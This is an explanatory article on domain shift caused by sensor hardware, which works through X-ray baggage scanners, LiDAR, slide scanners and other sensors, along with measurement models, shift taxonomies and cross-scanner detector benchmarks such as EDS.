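# Domain shift caused by sensor hardware: why detectors fail on another machine, and how to keep them reliable

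## What separates a shift caused by the sensor from one caused by the environment?

Hardware shift is a change in data caused by the measuring instrument rather than the things it measures. It matters for detectors, which are machine-learning models trained to find or flag something in sensor data, such as a knife in an X-ray image of a suitcase, a tumour in a mammogram, or a person climbing a fence. The training examples usually come from one or a few instruments. Another instrument of the same kind may have different components, settings or built-in software, or more years of use, which makes its data differ from the training data even when it measures the same objects. The detector often performs worse on this new data.

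Suppose a company trains a detector on labelled images from one model of baggage scanner, and an airport installs it at a checkpoint that uses another maker's scanner. Travellers still pack the same bottles and scissors. Beihang University's *Object Detection Under X-ray Security Inspection Scenario* describes how a research group set up a similar situation by putting objects at random into prepared packages and sending the packages through three machines of different makes and ages. The usual score for object detectors is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. In *ALDI-ray*, Heidari, Wang and Zuo (2025) report that a standard detector trained on one machine's images and tested on another's scored between 31 and 46 mAP, depending on the pair of machines.

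A domain is a set of data recorded under one set of conditions. The images from the training machine are the source domain, and the images from the checkpoint, where the detector has to work, are the target domain. Domain shift is any difference between the data distributions of source and target, whether it comes from the scanner, the building around it or the luggage.

### A model of the measurement

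A short formula keeps these causes apart:

x = f(z, e, h) + ε

Here z is the scene, the physical things in front of the instrument. Its label y is, in this case, which prohibited items the bag holds and where they are. The environment e covers surrounding conditions such as temperature, lighting or background vibration. The instrument h covers components, geometry, settings, built-in processing and wear. The function f turns all of this into the recorded data x, which is the detector's only input, and ε is random noise whose size may depend on the instrument.

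If only e changes between source and target, the result is an environmental shift. If only h changes, it is a hardware shift. And if travellers start to carry different things, or knives become rarer, then the scenes or the class frequencies have changed while the measurement works exactly as before. For a domain d, the distribution of data and labels is

P_d(x, y) = ∫ P(x | z, e, h) · P_d(z, y) · P_d(e) · P_d(h) dz de dh

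and each kind of shift alters one of the three factors that carry the subscript d.

Writing it this way assumes that scenes, surroundings and instruments vary independently, but in real data they often don't. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the example of a brain tumour model trained on research scans from a 3-tesla MRI machine, mostly of older patients, and then used in clinics with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines. Image quality changes with the scanner, and brain size and the mix of tumour types change because the clinic patients are younger, so the measured drop in accuracy combines both effects.

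Comparisons between public datasets have the same weakness. *CRaFT-XDet* (2026) presents a baggage detector with a sensitivity (the share of prohibited items it flags) of 93.9 percent in its main test. Without further training, sensitivity was 84.0 percent on the OPIXray dataset and 79.8 percent on HiXray, and the paper treats these as results across scanners. But OPIXray contains five kinds of cutting tool, according to Beihang University, while HiXray comes from daily inspections at an international airport and its eight categories include laptops, phones and water. *CRaFT-XDet* links the remaining gap to differences in the image backgrounds. These results don't show how many of the ten or fourteen lost points are due to the scanner. The prepared packages of the Beihang experiment are better evidence, although Heidari and colleagues note that the group collected its three sets of images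 in different periods, so the contents may not match perfectly either.

### How this fits the standard types of dataset shift

Several of these changes have established names in statistics. Storkey (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), while the relation P(y | x) stays the same. Storkey's example is a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking habits. A smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily, but not the risk for a person with given habits, so a correct model does not need to change. In prior probability shift, more often called label shift, the class frequencies P(y) change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

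Moving a detector to a new scanner usually changes P(y | x), the probability of a label y given a recorded value x, so it does not usually count as covariate shift, in which only the distribution of x changes. Suppose z is how strongly a spot in the bag absorbs X-rays, on a scale from 0 to 1. The source machine records x = z, and the detector has learned that values above 0.60 mean dense metal. If the target machine amplifies its signal more, so that x = 1.2z, a thick glass bottle with z = 0.55 is recorded as 0.66 and raises an alarm. If it amplifies the signal less, so that x = 0.8z, a steel blade with z = 0.70 is recorded as 0.56 and passes. The same recorded value therefore stands for different materials on different machines. A common remedy for covariate shift is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the target data, but this would not help here because those examples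 would still match recorded values to materials as they appear on the source machine.

Real images contain much more information than a single number, and may include traces of the machine that made them, such as a noise texture. A model that could recognise the machine from these traces could in principle apply the right rule to each. One relation P(y | x) would then hold across both machines, and the problem would formally be covariate shift again. But training data from only one scanner contain no examples of the other's texture, so a model can't learn to recognise it from them. Castro and colleagues point out that learning under covariate shift makes sense only if the training data cover the variation in the target data, and that nothing guarantees how a model will behave outside that range.

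Storkey uses "domain shift" to mean a change in the measurement. A true quantity x₀ stays fixed and determines the label, but the observer sees only x = f(x₀), and f can differ between training and use. The term now has a broader meaning, covering any difference between source and target. Castro and colleagues apply Storkey's idea to medical imaging. They treat the image X as an imperfect measurement of the patient's hidden anatomy Z, and allow the measurement to depend on the domain. They then classify shifts by which part of the process has changed.

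| Type in Castro and colleagues | Nearest general term | What changes | Counterpart at a baggage checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population shift | Covariate shift | P(Z) | Travellers pack differently |
| Prevalence shift | Label shift | P(Y) | Knives become rarer |
| Annotation shift | Concept shift | P(Y given X) | Inspectors adopt a new rule on what counts as a weapon |
| Manifestation shift | Conditional shift | P(Z given Y) | Ceramic knives replace steel ones |
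| Acquisition shift | Domain shift in Storkey's sense | P(X given Z) | Another scanner |

The rows that apply depend partly on where the labels come from. If a radiologist outlines a tumour on the image, the image is a cause of the label, and the shifts to check for are population and annotation shift. If a laboratory has confirmed a disease that shaped the tissue, the label is a cause of the image, and the shifts to check for are prevalence and manifestation shift instead. Acquisition shift can occur in both settings.

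Hardware shift belongs in the bottom row, along with many other kinds of shift. In the measurement model, P(X | Z) averages over both e and h, so a change in either one counts as acquisition shift. Castro and colleagues list scanner, resolution, contrast, modality and protocol together. Storkey's main example is gamma correction, which adjusts pixel brightness along a fixed type of curve. It can describe the difference between two cameras with different calibration, or the change when one camera is moved from a bright place to a dark one. Grouping these cases is statistically correct, since the images may look alike in both. The cases differ in their cause, and identifying it requires knowledge from outside the data.

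### The definition of endogenous shift

In *Exploring Endogenous Shift for Cross-Domain Detection*, Tao, Li and colleagues (2022) argue that earlier work on moving detectors between domains mostly dealt with perceptible differences caused by the environment. They distinguish these from "endogenous shift", which is usually hard to notice and comes mainly from intrinsic factors such as the imaging mechanism and hardware components. For X-ray machines, they name hardware parameters and wear as such factors.

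This definition combines where a difference comes from with whether people notice it, but the two need not go together. A slow rise in background vibration is external, and people looking at the recordings may not spot it. A failed row of sensing elements is intrinsic to the sensor, but the stripe it leaves across every image is easy to see. Tao and colleagues allow for such cases with the word "usually", while Heidari and colleagues drop the qualification and describe endogenous differences as not visually apparent to human observers. It seems better to define the shift by its origin and check its visibility in each case, because otherwise a hardware fault would stop counting as a hardware shift once somebody noticed it.

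An experimenter can at least control where a shift comes from. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek and colleagues (2024) photographed 2,000 images from a standard collection with a real camera, varying the room light and the camera settings separately. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has about 202,000 photographs. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), each scene in the test set appears under 27 combinations of light sensitivity (ISO), shutter speed and aperture, with three levels of each, both with the lights on and with them off. This design holds the scene (z) constant, so one can change the camera settings (h) while keeping the lighting (e) fixed, or the reverse.

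The same dataset also contains five photographs of each scene under each lighting condition, taken with automatic exposure. Shifts in these photographs are harder to attribute to either the sensor or the environment. When the lights go off, the camera may automatically use a slower shutter speed or a higher ISO, so the photograph is affected by both the change in lighting and the resulting change in camera settings.

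### Borderline cases

For the detector, a software upgrade inside the machine is a hardware shift, even though no component has changed. This is because f covers everything between the scene and the recorded data, including the processing that turns raw readings into an image. When a vendor upgrades the image-processing software of a mammography machine, for example, the same breast in the same room yields a different image.

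Knowing that an operator's protocol changed isn't enough to tell whether the sensor or the environment caused a shift, because a protocol can affect both. If it fixes a setting such as the exposure, it acts through h, which is why Castro and colleagues list protocol alongside scanner. If it tells staff how to position a patient or lay a bag on the belt, it changes the scene. A protocol can also determine which recordings staff keep. Castro and colleagues regard the effect of discarding noisy scans as akin to acquisition shift, whereas selecting patients by anatomy resembles population shift.

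Temperature is trickier, but a term from metrology, the science of measurement, helps. An influence quantity doesn't affect the thing being measured but changes the relation between the instrument's reading and the result. The JCGM's *influence quantity*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, gives the example of the temperature of a micrometer used to measure a rod. The rod's own temperature doesn't count as one, because a warm rod really is longer and the definition of its length may include a temperature. Electropedia's *influence quantity* (2001), an entry in the vocabulary of electrical engineering, adds that such quantities can originate in the measured system, the equipment or the environment.

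A hot afternoon can therefore cause three kinds of change. First, it can warm the object, which changes z. Second, it can warm a temperature-sensitive component and alter its response. This change originates in e but takes effect inside the instrument. If the response returns to normal in the evening, "environmental shift" is the more useful name, since a thermometer reading would predict the change. Third, the heat can permanently age the component. The response then stays altered on cool days too, so the change counts as instrument wear. Metrologists draw nearly the same boundary. The JCGM's entry *instrumental drift* limits that term to changes in the instrument's own properties and excludes changes in the measured quantity or in any recognised influence quantity.

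A sensor's mounting makes it hard to say where the instrument ends and the environment begins. *Physics-Aware Machine Learning for Seismic and Volcanic Signal Interpretation* (Thorossian, 2026) lists sensor type, instrument response, sampling rate and installation conditions together as sources of domain shift. It models the spectrum recorded at a station s as G_s(f)·S(f), where f is now frequency, S is the spectrum of the source, and G_s is the station's transfer function. This is the measurement model applied to a single kind of signal. An engineer can measure the seismometer's response on a test bench and divide it out, which the survey counts among the standard first steps. G_s still includes the effects of the ground under the station and the contact between ground and sensor, which no bench test of the seismometer will reveal. A bracket that travels with the sensor is reasonably part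 of h and the soil is part of e, but a loose bolt between the two could be assigned to either.

A fence alarm has all these difficulties at once. In distributed fibre-optic sensing, an optical cable along the perimeter detects vibrations through changes in the light it carries. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded people climbing a wire mesh fence, barbed wire, a wall and a type of netting. The interferometer was of the same kind throughout, but the same act produced signals that differed in strength, frequency and pulse shape. *DUPLE*, their paper, attributes the differences to where the cable was installed, the contact material, the distance from the source of the vibration and the coupling between cable and structure.

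The team measured the effect on recognition by training models on some structures and testing them on one left out. In a benchmark with two fences and four types of event, a conventional neural network working on spectrograms identified 42 percent of events correctly on average. A Transformer working on the raw signal averaged 22 percent, about the same as random guessing. The team's method, given five labelled examples of each type of event from the new fence, reached 63 percent. In a second benchmark, the same method had an F1 score (which penalises both missed events and false alarms) of 95 out of 100 on the netting but only 52 on the wall.

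Hardware does not explain all of this shift. Even if the light source and interferometer were identical and working perfectly at both sites, the signals would differ because the fence carries the vibration to the cable. The move is a hardware shift if the fence counts as part of the sensing element, and an environmental shift if the instrument ends at the cable's jacket. The second reading is more natural in most respects, since adjusting the interferometer against a reference would not remove the difference. Class frequencies also differ in the first benchmark, where climbing makes up 33 percent of the recordings from one fence and 13 percent from the other. The second benchmark has nearly the same class mix on every structure, so its results are easier to interpret. Rain is one of the four events that models have to recognise in the first benchmark, which makes it part of the scene and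 its label, whereas for a camera watching the same fence it would be part of the environment.

### Why the cause matters

Some later papers do not separate the two kinds of shift. *GDDS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of defects in solar panels, adopts the term "endogenous shift" and lists weather, wind and dust among its causes. *Photovoltaic Defect Image Generator with Boundary Alignment Smoothing Constraint for Domain Shift* (2025) applies the term to differences between production lines, including the spacing of grid lines, which is a property of the photographed product. This loose usage may do little harm to someone who only wants a detector that tolerates every kind of variation, but it does harm anyone who has to decide what to do about one particular machine.

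An engineer can isolate a hardware shift by sending the same bag through two scanners in the same room. Because the scene is identical and the surroundings are nearly so, any difference beyond random noise can be attributed to the scanners. The JCGM defines a similar concept in metrology, *variation due to an influence quantity*, as the difference in reading for a given measured value when a single condition takes two values in turn. Such comparisons are not always possible. Last winter's weather can't be repeated for a second sensor, and patients can seldom be scanned twice because every extra X-ray exposure adds dose, though a test object of known composition can stand in for a patient.

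A calibration correction measured once for a given scanner holds until someone changes a setting or a part, or until wear alters the response. A correction for temperature has to change with the temperature. Hardware shifts are also easier to simulate than environmental ones, at least where the maker discloses what the machine does, because a scanner has a limited number of components and settings, while the possible surroundings of an outdoor sensor have no obvious limit.

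Mistaking a change in the scenes for a change in the instrument is probably more harmful than the reverse. Storkey suggests estimating gamma correction by matching the pixel distributions of two photographs. The photographs need not line up, but the method depends on their showing similar scenes. Suppose passengers at the new airport carry more laptops, so that its X-ray images are darker on average. A correction fitted to match the old distribution would brighten every image to make up for the laptops, and knives would look paler than in the training data.

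## How do hardware settings and wear change the data?

Each step in producing an X-ray baggage scan depends on parts that differ between models or change with age. A belt carries the bag through a tunnel while a tube sends a thin, fan-shaped X-ray beam across it. A line of sensing elements on the far side measures how much of the beam gets through, building the image strip by strip. D’Arcy, Márquez-Grant and Lane (2019), in *Baggage scanners and their use as an imaging resource*, explain that the sensing elements sit in two layers, one for lower and one for higher X-ray energies. The machine uses the two readings to estimate the average atomic number at each point, which determines the colour on the screen.

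### The beam and the bag

The tube produces X-rays with a range of energies, called its spectrum. The tube voltage sets the highest energy, and a metal filter in front of the tube absorbs many of the lowest-energy rays. *Splat-Based Metal Artifact Reduction in Cone-Beam CT* (2026), which covers medical and industrial scanners, relates the spectrum to tube voltage, filter material and filter thickness. Baggage scanners also differ in these settings. For example, the Smiths machine that D'Arcy and colleagues used runs at 140 kilovolts, while the Rapiscan 620DV in *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening* (2019) runs at 160.

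An X-ray tube's beam also changes with age. Over the years, electrons roughen the tube's metal target, and evaporated metal settles on the window where the X-rays exit. The rough surface and the deposit both absorb X-rays, especially low-energy ones, so the beam weakens and its average energy rises.

The spectrum of the X-ray beam affects how transparent an object such as a bottle looks, because the same material blocks rays of different energies to different degrees. *XSeg* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a collection of baggage images, describes two processes that cause most of this blocking below 200 kiloelectronvolts. Photoelectric absorption is proportional to Z³/E³, where Z is the material's atomic number and E is the ray's energy, so doubling the energy cuts absorption to an eighth. Compton scattering, in which rays bounce off electrons, decreases more slowly as the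 energy rises.

The attenuation law puts this into numbers:

I = I₀ exp(−μt)

I₀ is the intensity without an object, I the intensity behind it, t the thickness of the object and μ its attenuation coefficient. A real beam contains many energies, so μ is an effective value, averaged over the spectrum and the response of the sensing elements. For example, if 4 cm of a hypothetical material has an effective μ of 0.50 per cm on one machine, it lets through exp(−2.0), or 13.5 percent of the beam. On a machine with a harder beam, where μ is 0.45 per cm, it lets through exp(−1.8), or 16.5 percent, so the same object looks 22 percent brighter.

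The gap also grows with thickness. With the same two coefficients, it is about 5 percent for 1 cm of material and 49 percent for 8 cm. Other materials have different coefficients, so the gap varies with both thickness and material, and no single brightness adjustment can make the two machines agree across a whole bag. The effective μ is itself a simplification, because a thick object absorbs the lower-energy rays first and leaves a more penetrating beam for the material behind it.

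### Gain and noise in the sensing elements

In a typical sensing element, a scintillator turns X-rays into light and a photodiode turns the light into an electrical signal. The element's gain is the size of the signal for a given amount of radiation. No two elements have exactly the same gain. Years of radiation can also lower the gain by making the scintillator less transparent to the light it produces.

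In the example above, a 10 percent loss of gain has the same effect on a pixel as an extra 0.21 cm of material (−ln(0.9)/0.50). The whole bag looks slightly thicker if all the elements lose gain together, while a loss in only one element leaves a dark line along the direction of travel.

Scanners normally correct this with an empty belt. *A Curve-based Material Recognition Method in MeV Dual-energy X-ray Imaging System* (2014) describes the procedure for cargo scanners: subtract the background signal, then divide by the reading I₀. With g for the gain, and the background already subtracted, the corrected value is

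g I₀ exp(−μt) / (g I₀) = exp(−μt)

and the gain cancels. The difference in spectrum does not. On an empty belt t is zero, so transmission is 100 percent whatever the value of μ. Both machines in the example can pass this calibration perfectly and still disagree by 22 percent about the object. Spectrum differences can even occur within one image. In the cargo scanner, both the intensity and the spectrum vary with height in the beam, and they fluctuate from one strip to the next as the accelerator that produces the X-rays changes state.

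Calibration also doesn't remove random noise. X-rays arrive at random, so a pixel that receives N of them on average varies by about √N. Suppose 10,000 rays reach a sensing element when the belt is empty. Behind the 4 cm object about 1,350 remain, and the random variation is 2.7 percent of the signal. If an ageing tube emits half as many rays, calibration restores the average brightness, but the variation rises to 3.8 percent. An amplifier fault that halved the signal would look the same before calibration, but it would also halve the random variation, so the ratio would stay at 2.7 percent. Two machines with the same average brightness can therefore have different noise textures.

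In medical imaging, *AdverX-Ray* (2025) compared X-ray images of a clock taken with one system at several dose levels, and the fine detail changed with the dose. The distance between source and image also varied, which can alter sharpness and magnification, so dose may not explain every difference.

### From two energies to a coloured image

In a detector with two layers of sensing elements, the front layer absorbs mostly low-energy X-rays and the back layer receives the rest. A sheet of copper between them can sharpen this separation. *Benefits of using removable filters in dual-layer flat panel detectors* describes a medical design from the 1980s with 0.38 mm of copper between two different scintillators. Its designers reported that removing the copper markedly reduced the energy separation. More recent medical panels use the same scintillator in both layers, 200 and 550 micrometres thick,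 with 1 mm of copper between them. For detector arrays used in luggage inspection, among other applications, *On the Response of a Micro Non-Destructive Testing X-ray Detector* lists zinc selenide in front and cadmium tungstate behind as a common pair. Two scanners with identical X-ray tubes can therefore divide the spectrum differently.

To estimate the material, a machine can compare the logarithms of the two transmissions:

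R = ln(T_low) / ln(T_high) = μ_low / μ_high

Thickness cancels out of R, which is higher for heavier elements because photoelectric absorption makes them much more opaque to low-energy rays. Gain errors change R unless calibration has removed them. For example, suppose a material has μ_low = 0.60 and μ_high = 0.50, so R is 1.20. If the low-energy layer has lost 10 percent of its gain, R rises to 1.25 for a piece 4 cm thick and to 1.41 for a piece 1 cm thick. A thin object would look like a heavier material, and its colour could change while the colour of a thick piece of the same material stayed the same.

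A lookup table then turns the measurements into colours. According to D'Arcy and colleagues, all manufacturers use orange for organic materials, with an average atomic number below 11, and blue for heavy elements above 18. Green covers the range between, which includes aluminium and glass, and black marks areas the beam can't penetrate. Near the boundaries, a small change in a material can change its colour. In the team's own scans, fresh bone came out orange and dry bone green, which they attribute to water content.

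Makers share this palette but not the exact shades and rules. Smiths and Rapiscan, for example, each use a proprietary colour scheme. Gao and colleagues show that images from the public datasets PIDray and PIXray have a greenish cast, while images from HiXray, another public dataset, do not. The datasets also contain different bags, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the colour scheme, but a cast over the whole image is hard to explain by luggage alone.

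A scanner's geometry also affects the image. *Towards Automatic Threat Detection*, a survey by Akcay and Breckon (2020), reports that the Rapiscan 620DV takes two views at nearly right angles, and that a Smiths 6040i used for one research dataset takes four. D'Arcy and colleagues passed a standard test plate through their scanner in three positions and found strong distortion on one side of the belt, less on the other and none visible in the middle. Their belt could run at 0.20 or 0.24 metres per second. If the sensing elements take the same number of readings per second at both speeds, the readings are 20 percent further apart along the belt at the higher speed.

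### What differs in other sensors

LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points in three dimensions. The pulses leave the sensor in beams at fixed vertical angles, and both the number of beams and their spread vary between models. Wei, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR Distillation*, compare the sensors behind three driving datasets:

| Dataset | Beams | Vertical range | Average points per beam |
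|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 64 | −17.6° to 2.4° | 2,258 |
| KITTI | 64 | −23.6° to 3.2° | 1,863 |
| nuScenes | 32 | −30.0° to 10.0° | 1,084 |

The nuScenes sensor has half as many beams as the Waymo sensor but spreads them over twice the angle, so only about 16 of its beams fall within the Waymo sensor's angular range. If the beams were evenly spaced, neighbouring beams would be about 16 cm apart at a distance of 30 metres on the Waymo sensor and 65 cm apart on the nuScenes sensor. At that distance, a car 1.5 metres tall would be hit by about nine Waymo beams but only two nuScenes beams. Since each nuScenes beam also has about half as many points, the car would return roughly an eighth as many points to the nuScenes sensor. As a laser weakens with wear, the faintest echoes disappear first, usually those from dark or distant surfaces.

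Slide scanners photograph thin slices of stained tissue through a microscope. In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned 48 slides on five machines and cut out 480 matching regions. They attribute the differences in colour, texture and contrast partly to the scanners' optics and sensor characteristics. Three of the machines had clearly different colour statistics from a reference scanner, one of the five, when compared patch by patch. The lamp also contributes, because its brightness and colour can change with age. Many imaging systems sharpen the picture by exaggerating the difference between neighbouring pixels, which makes the edges of cell nuclei crisper but also amplifies noise and can draw a pale halo around dark objects. Ryu and colleagues resized every region to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, about 0.78 micrometres per pixel, so their images probably understate how much scanners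 differ in fine detail.

A microphone records some pitches more strongly than others, a pattern called its frequency response. At a frequency where one microphone is 6 decibels less sensitive than another, it records about half the amplitude. If that difference is at high pitches, it might make a detector for breaking glass less reliable without affecting a detector for engine noise. The response changes when dust blocks the microphone's opening, or when the charged film in an electret microphone, a common type, slowly loses its charge.

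Gas sensors are probably the clearest case of ageing. Many contain a material whose electrical properties change on contact with certain gases. Yan, Kou and Zhang (2016) note in *Learning Domain-Invariant Subspace using Domain Features and Independence Maximization* that manufacturing differences make supposedly identical instruments respond differently to the same gas, and that chemical sensors often lose sensitivity over time. As sensitivity falls, the same reading indicates a higher concentration. For example, if a sensor produces 10 units of signal per part per million when new and 5 units a few years later, a reading of 50 indicates 5 parts per million at first and 10 later.

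### Four kinds of effect

An engineer's options for handling these changes depend less on the type of sensor than on how the changes affect the information in the signal.

| Effect | Examples | Can it be undone in principle? |
|---|---|---|
| Shift or rescaling | Lower gain, higher background signal, different colour balance or frequency response | Yes, if the relation between old and new values is known and each new value has only one old value |
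| Change in noise | Weaker X-ray beam, lower dose | No, though averaging repeated measurements reduces noise |
| Change in sampling or resolution | Fewer LiDAR beams, faster belt, blurrier lens | Only from fine to coarse |
| Loss of information | Steel too thick for the beam, overexposed pixels, pitches above the recorder's limit | No |

A rescaling x′ = ax + b can be undone exactly with x = (x′ − b)/a, but only within the range that the instrument can record. If the scale ends at 1 and the gain rises by 20 percent, every value above about 0.83 is recorded as 1, and no formula can recover the differences between those values. Noise can also make a correction less accurate. If a microphone hardly responds to a pitch, dividing by that response restores the sound but also amplifies the noise.

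The difference in X-ray spectrum rescales the readings by an amount that depends on material and thickness. An engineer can still undo much of this if the scanner keeps both energy readings. For most ordinary materials, the two readings are enough to estimate how much photoelectric absorption and how much Compton scattering took place. An engineer who knows the other machine's spectrum can then calculate what that machine would have recorded. This works less well when the materials are hard to tell apart. Ignatyev, Munro and colleagues (2011) note in *A New Generation of X-ray Baggage Scanners* that dual-energy machines have difficulty with objects of similar attenuation. *The outcome of the forensic triage preceding disaster victim identification* puts the voltage needed to distinguish dense metals such as steel, brass and lead at 200 to 300 kilovolts, above that of both baggage scanners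 described here.

A detector may not receive the two energy readings. CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), a Swiss survey of ten companies that sell detectors for airport checkpoints, says that products for two-dimensional scanners that run on a separate computer typically connect between the scanner and its monitor. They work on the finished coloured image. Gao and colleagues warn that this colouring distorts the energy readings in a non-linear way and blurs subtle features. Their own model uses the brightest and darkest of the three colour channels as stand-ins for the two energies. This may help the model find objects, but it can't recover the original readings in general, because each maker chooses its own colours. A difference that an engineer could correct inside the scanner may therefore be impossible to correct in the coloured image.

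An engineer can delete beams from dense LiDAR data to imitate a cheaper sensor, but filling in missing beams requires guessing where the surfaces were. When Wei and colleagues filled them in with interpolation and with a neural network, the invented points distorted the shapes of objects, and the detector did worse than on the sparse data. It is therefore easier to adapt training data from a good instrument for use with a poor one than to improve the poor instrument's output. Similarly, adding noise to a clean image is easier than removing it from a noisy one.

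Some instruments are designed to remove part of the rescaling. Medical CT scanners express their values on a scale fixed by water and air, while ordinary MRI brightness has no such physical scale. This difference would be consistent with *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024), which found the most severe problems in MRI, moderate ones in X-ray images and minimal ones in CT. The paper itself suggests that image features depend on scanner settings to different degrees in the three techniques, but it did not test this hypothesis separately.

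### Differences between units and drift within one unit

Each of the four effects can be present from the day of installation or develop later. For gain, the two sources can be written as

g(t) = g₀ · (1 + u) · w(t)

where g₀ is the design value for the model, u is the fixed deviation of one particular unit, and w(t) is the effect of wear, which starts at 1 and changes with time t. Another model has another g₀. Two new machines from the same production line share g₀ but differ in u, and only w(t) makes a machine differ from its own past.

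An engineer can measure g₀ and u once, when the machine arrives, but must measure wear repeatedly, and more often if w(t) changes quickly. A new tube or a replaced row of sensing elements can also change w(t) abruptly by returning part of the machine to its original state. Training images collected from a single scanner over several years may therefore come from several different states of the machine, even though they are all labeled with the same machine name.

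Yan and colleagues make a similar division for gas sensors. They treat variation between instruments as a discrete change and drift as a continuous one, and label each sample with its device and measurement time. Their "drift" includes wear, but also changes in operating conditions and in the gas source. A time label can show that readings have changed, but not which of these causes is responsible.

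There is little evidence on how much individual scanners of the same model differ. Most of the companies in CASRA's survey said that their detectors need no calibration beyond the scanner's usual one, and some make minor adjustments. CASRA infers that the detectors tolerate variation within and between machines of the same model as long as the signal-to-noise ratio, which the scanners typically monitor, stays high enough. That inference rests on what sellers said about installation, and a good signal-to-noise ratio does not rule out a changed spectrum.

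Tao and colleagues' benchmark cannot separate the effect of wear from that of the model either, because its three X-ray machines differ in make as well as age. To do so, researchers would have to scan the same bags on several units of one model with different amounts of use, or on one unit over several years.

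## How much accuracy is lost when the sensor changes?

Write A(i→j) for the score of a detector trained on data from instrument i and tested on data from instrument j. Suppose a detector scores 80 on its own scanner and 60 on another. The loss of 20 points has two possible causes. The detector may be badly matched to the second scanner, or the second scanner may produce poorer images, on which any detector would do worse. A third score, from a detector trained on the second scanner, tells these apart:

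A(1→1) − A(1→2) = [A(1→1) − A(2→2)] + [A(2→2) − A(1→2)]

The first bracket is the difference in data quality, and the second is the loss caused by the mismatch. If a detector trained on data from the second scanner scores 65 there, only 5 of the 20 lost points come from the mismatch. Retraining could recover those 5 points, but recovering the other 15 would probably require a better scanner. If a study reports the losses in both directions, averaging them cancels the quality terms and leaves only the average loss from mismatch.

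This calculation needs the same scenes on both instruments, especially if the score is mAP. Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that are correct. Average precision is the mean precision for one class of object over all levels of sensitivity, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all classes. If one set of test bags contains fewer knives, false alarms make up a larger share of all knife alarms, so the score falls even if the detector and the machine are the same.

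### Which studies isolate the hardware

A simulator gives the tightest control over the scene. Fang, Zhou and colleagues (*LiDAR-CS Dataset*, 2023) used one to generate the same street scenes for six LiDAR sensors. Richter, Faion and colleagues (*Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks*, 2022) came close on real roads by mounting two LiDAR models on one car. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, 2026) fixed several phones in a single bracket, carried them through a mine, and trained models to recognise locations from the magnetic field. Baggage and hospital studies have looser control because nobody scanned the same bag or patient on every machine.

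| Study, from most to least controlled | Scenes | What else changes | Score on the training sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Identical, but simulated | Nothing | Yes |
| Richter and colleagues | Same drives, recorded simultaneously | Position on the car's roof | Yes, as ratios |
| Platte and colleagues | Same walks in the first comparison | Later a new person, then 34 months | Yes, but inflated |
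| Tao and colleagues | Similar prepared packages | Packing and collection period | No |
| *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* | Different patients | Patients, and possibly hospitals | Yes |
| *CRaFT-XDet* | Different luggage | Object classes, sites and labelling | Yes |

Tests across public baggage datasets deserve the least weight. The *CRaFT-XDet* detector, trained on SIXray, scored 93.9 mAP on that dataset, 88.5 on OPIXray and 81.7 on HiXray. The sensitivities of 84.0 and 79.8 percent mentioned earlier are only about 4 and 8 points below the comparable SIXray figure of 87.9 percent. The headline sensitivity of 93.9 percent comes from an easier task that treats all prohibited items as one class.

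Other results make it doubtful that the scanners caused even these losses. In *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques*, Cani, Diou and colleagues (2025) trained ten detectors separately on each of several datasets. Their standard YOLOv8 detector scored 86.8 on OPIXray after training on it, slightly less than *CRaFT-XDet* scored without training on it. The comparison is rough because the detectors differ, but it suggests that OPIXray is harder than SIXray.

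A stricter version of mAP shows this more clearly. Normally, a predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. The stricter version averages the score over ten overlap thresholds, from 50 to 95 percent. On this measure, *CRaFT-XDet* fell from 80.2 on SIXray to 42.0 on OPIXray, which the paper attributes to geometric distortions caused by the scanner. But YOLOv8 trained on OPIXray reached only 41.3, so most of the apparent loss would remain even if the detector were trained and tested on the same dataset.

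A more basic problem is that it is unclear what the HiXray score of 81.7 averages over. Cani and colleagues list SIXray's classes as guns, knives, wrenches, pliers and scissors, none of which is among HiXray's eight. A detector trained only on SIXray's classes cannot label a laptop or a bottle of water.

### Three baggage scanners without a reference score

The three-machine experiment with prepared packages is better controlled. Tao and colleagues published it as the Endogenous Domain Shift (EDS) benchmark, which has 14,219 images and 31,654 labelled objects. The ten classes are plastic bottles, glass bottles, pressurised containers, lighters, knives, scissors, umbrellas, laptops, power banks and other devices. Researchers train a detector on images from one machine and test it on images from another, which gives six transfers.

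Heidari and colleagues report scores for Faster R-CNN, an older standard detector, without adaptation to the new machine. *X-ray illicit object detection using hybrid CNN-transformer neural network architectures* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025) reports results for four newer detectors on the same six transfers. The table includes two of these, the standard YOLOv8 and a version that uses Next-ViT as its feature extractor.

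| Training machine → test machine | Faster R-CNN (Heidari and colleagues) | YOLOv8 (Cani and colleagues) | YOLOv8 with Next-ViT (Cani and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 30.9 | 48.2 | 51.2 |
| 1 → 3 | 42.0 | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| 2 → 1 | 35.2 | 45.4 | 51.5 |
| 2 → 3 | 45.8 | 61.9 | 64.8 |
| 3 → 1 | 46.1 | 58.7 | 62.4 |
| 3 → 2 | 41.1 | 59.0 | 62.6 |
| Average | 40.2 | 54.7 | 58.8 |

None of these scores was measured on the machine that supplied the training data. The benchmark's protocol does not require such a score, and neither group reports one. The low averages therefore do not show how much accuracy is lost when the machine changes. YOLOv8 scores 84.5 on HiXray and 89.7 on PIDray, another large collection, when training and test images come from the same dataset. These scores are not a direct baseline for EDS, because the two datasets contain different objects from EDS and each has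 roughly 30,000 or more training images, compared with fewer than 5,000 per machine in EDS.

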